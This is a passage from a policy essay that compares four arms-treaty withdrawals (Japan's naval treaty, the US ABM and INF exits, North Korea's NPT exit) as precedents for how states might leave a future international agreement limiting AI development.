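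Japan became free of the limits at the end of that year and laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. Navypedia's *Yamato battleships* gives its standard displacement as 63,200 tons, nearly twice the old limit. It carried 46-centimetre (about 18-inch) guns, according to C. Peter Chen of the World War II Database. A sister ship, *Musashi*, followed in August 1942. Japan then had the two most powerful battleships in the world, built in such secrecy that American and British intelligence did not know their true strength.

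Japan used much of the freedom it gained by leaving the naval treaties to build battleships, which mattered less than it had expected. PBS's *Anatomy of Yamato* notes that aircraft carriers had begun to eclipse battleships by the time *Yamato* entered service, and air attack sank the ship in April 1945.

The other powers did not rush to respond. Secretary of State Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would apply for two more years, which left time to negotiate. Because one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, Japan's exit also freed the United States, which had the largest industrial capacity, from the limits.

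Costlow, a think-tank analyst who is sceptical of arms control in general, argues that American restraint under the treaty tempted Japan into a race, and that slow American rearmament afterwards gave Japan an opening to attack. But he also says that treaties mostly confirm decisions governments have already made, and that Congress was cutting naval budgets for its own reasons. If so, the United States might have built just as slowly without a treaty.

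The United States did eventually build warships on a scale Japan could not match. U.S. Congress' *Naval Expansion Act* (1940) authorised another 1,325,000 tons. The 385,000 tons for capital ships exceeded Japan's entire capital-ship allowance under the treaty, and the 200,000 tons for carriers were about two and a half times its carrier allowance. The expansion was also a response to Germany. Time's *NAVY* attributed it to Hitler, and GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, a Navy account, mentions the fear that Germany would eliminate British sea power.

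Japanese leaders expected the US Navy to overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942 and treated this as a reason to attack soon, according to a government paper of September 1941 that Costlow quotes. In November the navy minister told colleagues that the fleet had a very good chance at the current ratio, but he was not confident about a war that reached its third year, according to ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*. Japan went to war and lost. Like the follower in Gan's example, it had an advantage only until the leader's greater capacity came into use.

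### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. A 1974 amendment allowed each one site with up to 100 interceptors. The two governments reasoned that neither would strike first if it could not block the other's retaliation.

By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was poor, and the United States led in missile defence technology. On 13 December President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In remarks that Finke quotes, he said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. One of the states that worried his administration was North Korea, which had fired a long-range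 rocket over Japan in 1998.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002. Work on a new site in Alaska began within days, and the first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty allowed. It gained the right to defend the entire country and to develop defences on ships and mobile launchers, which the treaty had prohibited.

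Even the leader, the United States, made slow progress. Its interceptors first hit a target of intercontinental range in a test in May 2017, nearly 15 years after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its 44 interceptors could not stop an attack by Russia, which has more than a thousand warheads ready for use.

Russia did little at first when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty that reduced both sides' deployed warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin unveiled new weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal.

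In the simple calculation for unequal parties, a leader far enough ahead could announce its exit and still expect to win. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty supports the idea that such a leader can leave openly, since Washington needed no secrecy and Russia was too weak to respond quickly. But the United States left mainly because much weaker states outside the treaty were developing missiles, not because it was trying to defeat Russia. A leader could leave an AI agreement for a similar reason if a country outside it began to look dangerous.

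### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the most unequal of the four. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, while every other member promised never to acquire any. North Korea joined in 1985 as a poor country with a small nuclear programme, far behind the leading nuclear states.

In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still gained from the threat. In 1994 the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production.

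That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. (The treaty requires three months' notice. Finke's survey gives six, which is the ABM Treaty's period.) It cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor the treaty. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

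North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The yield was probably below one kiloton. Its sixth test, in September 2017, was over 100 kilotons by most estimates, and by 2025 outside experts thought it had about 50 warheads. That is far fewer than the thousands the United States has, but North Korea wanted a deterrent, and a few dozen warheads are enough for that. Many laggards might have similarly limited aims.

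North Korea's exit in 2003 was only the last stage of a breakout that began inside the treaty. It produced its first plutonium in a reactor it ran while it was a member. If it had started from nothing in 2003, it would have needed much longer to build a weapon.

Western governments had suspected for more than a decade before North Korea's first test that it had a nuclear weapons programme, so other states had time to respond. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor but held back, partly because a war could have killed a huge number of people in South Korea. After 2003 North Korea and five other governments held talks, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions only once North Korea had tested a bomb. The sanctions isolated the country but did not reverse the programme. The MIRI draft also provides for sanctions and then force against a state that leaves, but the North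 Korean case shows that governments may know about a violation for years and still decide that stopping it would do too much harm.

### The United States and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. China was not a party and went on to build a large force of such missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who then led US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had joined.

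The United States was the leading military power, but it had no missiles of the type banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty because it had complied. It was therefore behind China in these missiles. It was also behind Russia if, as it had alleged since 2014 and Russia denied, Russia had broken the treaty with a new cruise missile. Costlow suggests that New START's caps on long-range weapons may have pushed Russian effort towards intermediate-range ones. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing the alleged breach, and officials also spoke openly about China.

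The exit took effect on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a land-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The country could move so quickly because the missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which its navy had fired from ships for decades. The army did not send a launcher for such missiles overseas until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines.

Russia offered not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region if the United States held back too. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it dropped its self-imposed restriction. China refused to join talks on a wider treaty and kept the missiles it had. America's exit from the INF Treaty narrowed a gap in one type of weapon, but it also let Russia openly build missiles it had allegedly been building in secret.

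Russia appears to have been better off breaking the treaty secretly than leaving it. If the American account is right, Russia could test and deploy missiles for several years while the United States complied. The episode resembles Gan's game more closely than the other three cases do, because the agreement ended when the party that noticed a secret breakout decided to stop complying. Washington did so about five years after it first publicly accused Russia.

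### How much rank explains

Both leaders and laggards have left arms treaties, for different reasons. Japan wanted equal status and freedom to build. North Korea wanted a deterrent, and had already used the threat of leaving to extract aid. The United States left two treaties, largely because of states that the limits did not bind. None of the four exits gave the state that left a decisive lead.

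The table compares how long each state waited between becoming free of the limits and getting something from it.

| Exit | Notice | Free of the limits | First result | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, naval treaty | December 1934 | End of 1936 | *Yamato* in service, December 1941 | 5 years |
| United States, ABM | December 2001 | June 2002 | First interceptor in its silo, July 2004 | 2 years |
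| North Korea, NPT | January 2003 | January 2003, by its own account | First nuclear test, October 2006 | 3 years 9 months |
| United States, INF | February 2019 | August 2019 | First test, August 2019 | 16 days |
| | | | First launcher abroad, April 2024 | 4 years 8 months |

These results are not equivalent, since a test is much less than a working force. But the two American exits produced results sooner than the others, which fits the expectation that a leader can use its freedom faster. A state's preparation before leaving mattered at least as much as its rank. The United States already had a missile it could fire from land, and North Korea had plutonium. To judge how quickly members of an AI agreement could benefit from leaving, an inspectorate would have to look at what they were allowed to prepare.

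Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because the Washington treaty was relatively successful while the ABM and NPT exits caused disputes. The Washington treaty is an odd precedent for this, since it did have an exit. No party could use it before the end of 1936, but after that any party could end the treaty for everyone without giving a reason. Its record better supports a long fixed term, though even that did not stop Japan from preparing its next ships before the term ended.

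### What four famous exits cannot show

Four cases are too few to tell whether leaders or laggards are more likely to leave, and people remember them because they ended badly or involved great powers. Helfer's figures don't answer the question either, because they exclude two-party treaties such as the ABM Treaty and cover only 1945 to 2004, which leaves out Japan's notice and the end of the INF Treaty. Helfer also could not tell from his data whether a few states account for most exits.

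Membership of the NPT may be more informative than any of the exits. About 190 states have joined, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has withdrawn. This is good evidence that states far behind usually stay in an agreement that keeps them there, as the simple calculation predicted. But it partly reflects who joined. India, Pakistan and Israel all wanted nuclear weapons and never signed, while many signatories had little interest in them or had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Governments that expect to want advanced AI might likewise refuse to sign a limit, so they would never be counted as leaving one.

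AI also differs from these weapons in ways that could change who gains. AI that speeds up AI research might let a state that moved first extend its head start, although a leader that restarted in time would get the same speedup and have more chips. A battleship does not help its owner design the next one, so Japan's early start did not grow, and the United States could respond slowly and still outbuild it. A leader in AI could also lose its advantage through theft, since a model's weights are far easier to copy than a fleet.

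The states in these cases also had less to fear from building the weapons they wanted. Japan risked bankruptcy and war when it left the naval treaty, but it did not risk losing control of its battleships. In the formal models, fear of an uncontrollable AI is a large part of what keeps both leaders and laggards in an agreement. Past arms treaties don't show how much that fear would restrain governments.
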